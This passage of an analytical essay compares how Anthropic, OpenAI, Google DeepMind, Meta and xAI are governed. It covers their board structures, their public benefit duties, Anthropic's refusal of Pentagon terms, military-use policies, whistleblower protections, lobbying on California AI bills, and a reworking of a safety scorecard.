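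OpenAI's history shows that a board can have full legal power and still see its decision reversed. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

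More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff said they might leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, offered to hire them. Among the five developers, this is the clearest case of how dependence on a supplier can weaken a board. The directors had not acted over a particular release, and a later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. But the same pressure could defeat a decision made purely for safety, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might face it too if the company's directors fired a popular chief executive.

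### Control at Google, Meta and xAI

None of the integrated developers has a body like the trust or the foundation. The institute's reviewers could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. The lab's head reports to Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and his super-voting shares let him choose the board that oversees him. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares his shares to the ones Anthropic plans to give its founders.

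xAI once had a legal duty to the public and dropped it. According to the institute, it became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly ended that status in May 2024, but continued to claim it in court for another year. SpaceX did not yet own xAI, so joining a larger group cannot explain the change. A duty that the controlling shareholder can cancel restrains him very little.

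### What a public benefit duty requires

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and its public purpose, which Anthropic defines as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not require them to put safety first, so a board could approve a risky release and argue that it had struck the right balance.

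Few people could challenge that argument in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot. The shareholders must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The duty is more useful as a defence for directors whom investors sue for putting safety ahead of profit.

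Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's duty more significant than OpenAI's foundation. This is doubtful because OpenAI's business now has the same legal form as Anthropic, and state attorneys general can hold the nonprofit that controls it to its charitable purpose. If legal form largely determined safety conduct, OpenAI would be at least as cautious as Anthropic, but their responses to the Pentagon suggest that it is not.

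### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic refused the demand in February 2026 and lost the contract. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

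Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

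The majority's reasoning could apply equally to Google or OpenAI, because every developer that runs its own closed models can change how they behave. Anthropic stood out because of its refusal, not because it had unusual power over its software.

The designation was a far greater danger to Anthropic than losing the contract. The contract was worth at most about 1% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone, a figure from Mowshowitz. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, initially said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so this ban could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing. The formal designation was narrower, and all three companies continued to offer Claude to other customers.

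A company with its own data centres would not have faced that danger. In this respect, Google could have refused more easily than Anthropic, and could have kept its models running while it fought in court.

But Google had more government business to lose. Its cloud division shares a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and a designation could have put that and other public contracts at risk. The Pentagon, however, might have hesitated to ban a company that runs part of its computing. A large cloud business therefore gives a company more to lose but also more bargaining power, and it is not clear which matters more.

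Google's past decisions suggest that neither integration nor leadership determines whether a developer accepts military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It then withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But in April 2026 it accepted the Pentagon's terms for Gemini. Google owned its data centres and Pichai was its chief executive both times, so neither integration nor a new leader explains the reversal. In the meantime, its cloud business had grown and competition over AI had become much fiercer.

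OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of Anthropic's refusal. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. According to the institute, xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Of the two independent developers, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed, as did two integrated developers.

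Anthropic's trust does not explain the refusal either, because its appointees did not become a board majority until two months later. The public benefit duty allowed the refusal but did not require it. The most direct explanation is that Amodei and his colleagues chose to refuse. Investors continued to support them, and Zinner puts the proceeds of the November share sales at about $117 billion.

### Reversals on military use and Anthropic's own record

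Four companies reversed their bans on military work, and the two independent developers did so first. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies that June. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google changed its policy three months later. xAI had no comparable ban.

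Despite its refusal, Anthropic is still involved in war. The institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements" and cited a reported link between Claude and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

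The link remains unproven, but Amodei's answer shows that the company's restrictions are narrow. They prohibit fully autonomous weapons but allow AI to help people choose targets. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that a fatal mistake by Claude would still fall within the rules. Amodei's uncertainty is a separate problem, because a company can't tell whether a customer has violated its restrictions if it can't see how the customer uses its model.

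The reviewers explicitly discussed military work only for Anthropic, even though the other companies had accepted fewer limits. Anthropic had started national security work early, so there was more to examine. The criticism is therefore evidence about Anthropic, but not about whether it behaved worse than its rivals.

### Whistleblowers and departing safety staff

Employees may be the only people who know that their leaders have ignored a danger. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy, and the other companies' scores rest partly on what they told the institute.

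Google's score is close to the independent developers' scores, and its policy is better on some items. Only Google earned full marks for protecting staff who go to the press after other channels fail. Anthropic scored zero on that item and on providing a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The lack of a separate channel is notable because Anthropic's chief executive has so much say over releases.

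The companies' treatment of critics does not always match their policies:

- **Anthropic** gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, and the institute found no public case of retaliation there.
- **OpenAI** had used such clauses and threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares, until the practice became public in 2024. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason.
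- **Google** faces a claim from a DeepMind engineer who says it dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes.
- **Meta** obtained an arbitration order that bars a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.
- **xAI** has published no policy, and a former engineer is suing over his dismissal.

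Some of these disputes have little to do with dangerous models. Wynn-Williams's book, for example, is about her years at Facebook. Her case is still relevant because AI safety researchers at Meta can see from it what might happen to them if they speak out.

Resignations are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

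A company that hires many people because of its mission will have more employees who could become disappointed with it. xAI had very few safety staff, so it was unlikely to see many resignations over safety. A public resignation is therefore better evidence of a particular dispute than of how a company compares with others.

### Lobbying on safety laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it, and a narrower bill, SB 53, followed in 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement.

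The institute's reviewers describe Anthropic's policy work as generally positive and Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticise OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for changing its position on Illinois's bill within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's backers. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026.

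Neither ownership nor mission predicts these positions well. OpenAI sided with Google and Meta against SB 1047 despite its nonprofit's mission. Musk endorsed the strictest of the bills while xAI had no published safety framework. A leader risks little by supporting a bill that never passes, so Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence about xAI's safety practices than the company's own testing.

Lobbying can also serve a company's commercial interests. Rules that a well-staffed developer already follows will burden its rivals more, so Anthropic could gain from such rules even if it sincerely believes in them. Commercial interest is a less likely motive for its refusal of the Pentagon, because that refusal brought an immediate penalty.

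### Scores without the governance grade

Using the institute's scorecard to show that mission-based legal structures improve safety would be circular, because a company can earn a better safety grade for having such a structure. One of the scorecard's six domains is governance and accountability, and one of the four indicators in that domain is whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety before profit.

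A simple check is to remove the domain and average the other five grades. Anthropic's are C+, B-, B-, D+ and B+ (2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3 and 3.3), which average 2.46. The table repeats this for each company. Its six-domain column is also calculated from letter grades, so it differs slightly from the published scores, which the institute calculated before rounding.

| Developer | All six domains | Without governance | Risk assessment and current harms only |
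|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Removing the governance grade does not change the ranking, and it reduces the independent developers' average lead only from about 1.18 points to 1.11. OpenAI's score rises slightly without the grade, so its foundation did not inflate its result. The grade adds 0.09 points to Anthropic's score, far less than Anthropic's lead over any rival.

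Companies also earn credit for mission and leadership in the safety-frameworks and information-sharing domains, though, so the last column keeps only the two domains closest to what companies and their models do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have identical grades in those two domains. The independent developers still lead by 1.16 points, but only because Anthropic is slightly ahead and Meta and xAI are far behind.

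Even Anthropic's lead on current harms partly reflects a policy choice by its leaders, since reviewers praised its limits on domestic surveillance when grading that category.

### When leadership is inferred from conduct

Explanations based on leadership are often circular too. People tend to call a company's leaders careful because the company acts carefully, and then cite the leaders' care to explain how the company acts. A fairer test would use evidence of the leaders' views from before the company acted.

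In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, signed it, but Zuckerberg and Musk did not. Krishan writes that xAI's chief executive signed, but the institute lists two xAI co-founders instead.

The signatures separate the three highest-scoring companies from the two lowest. They account for 91% of the variance in the scores in the table's last column, compared with 48% for the integrated or independent label. The support for leadership is weaker than it looks, because random labels would also pick out the top three companies one time in ten.

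The result depends heavily on how a leader's concern is measured. Musk did not sign that statement, but he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and has repeated such warnings since. If he counts as a concerned leader, the share of variance explained falls to 15%, below the 25% that random labels would explain on average. Google is also hard to classify, because Hassabis signed but Pichai, who oversees the lab, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out on AI.

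In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders both refused the Pentagon's terms, at considerable risk to the company, and replaced its general promise to pause with conditional ones. Someone who knew only that they worried about catastrophic AI could have predicted the refusal, but probably not the weaker promises.
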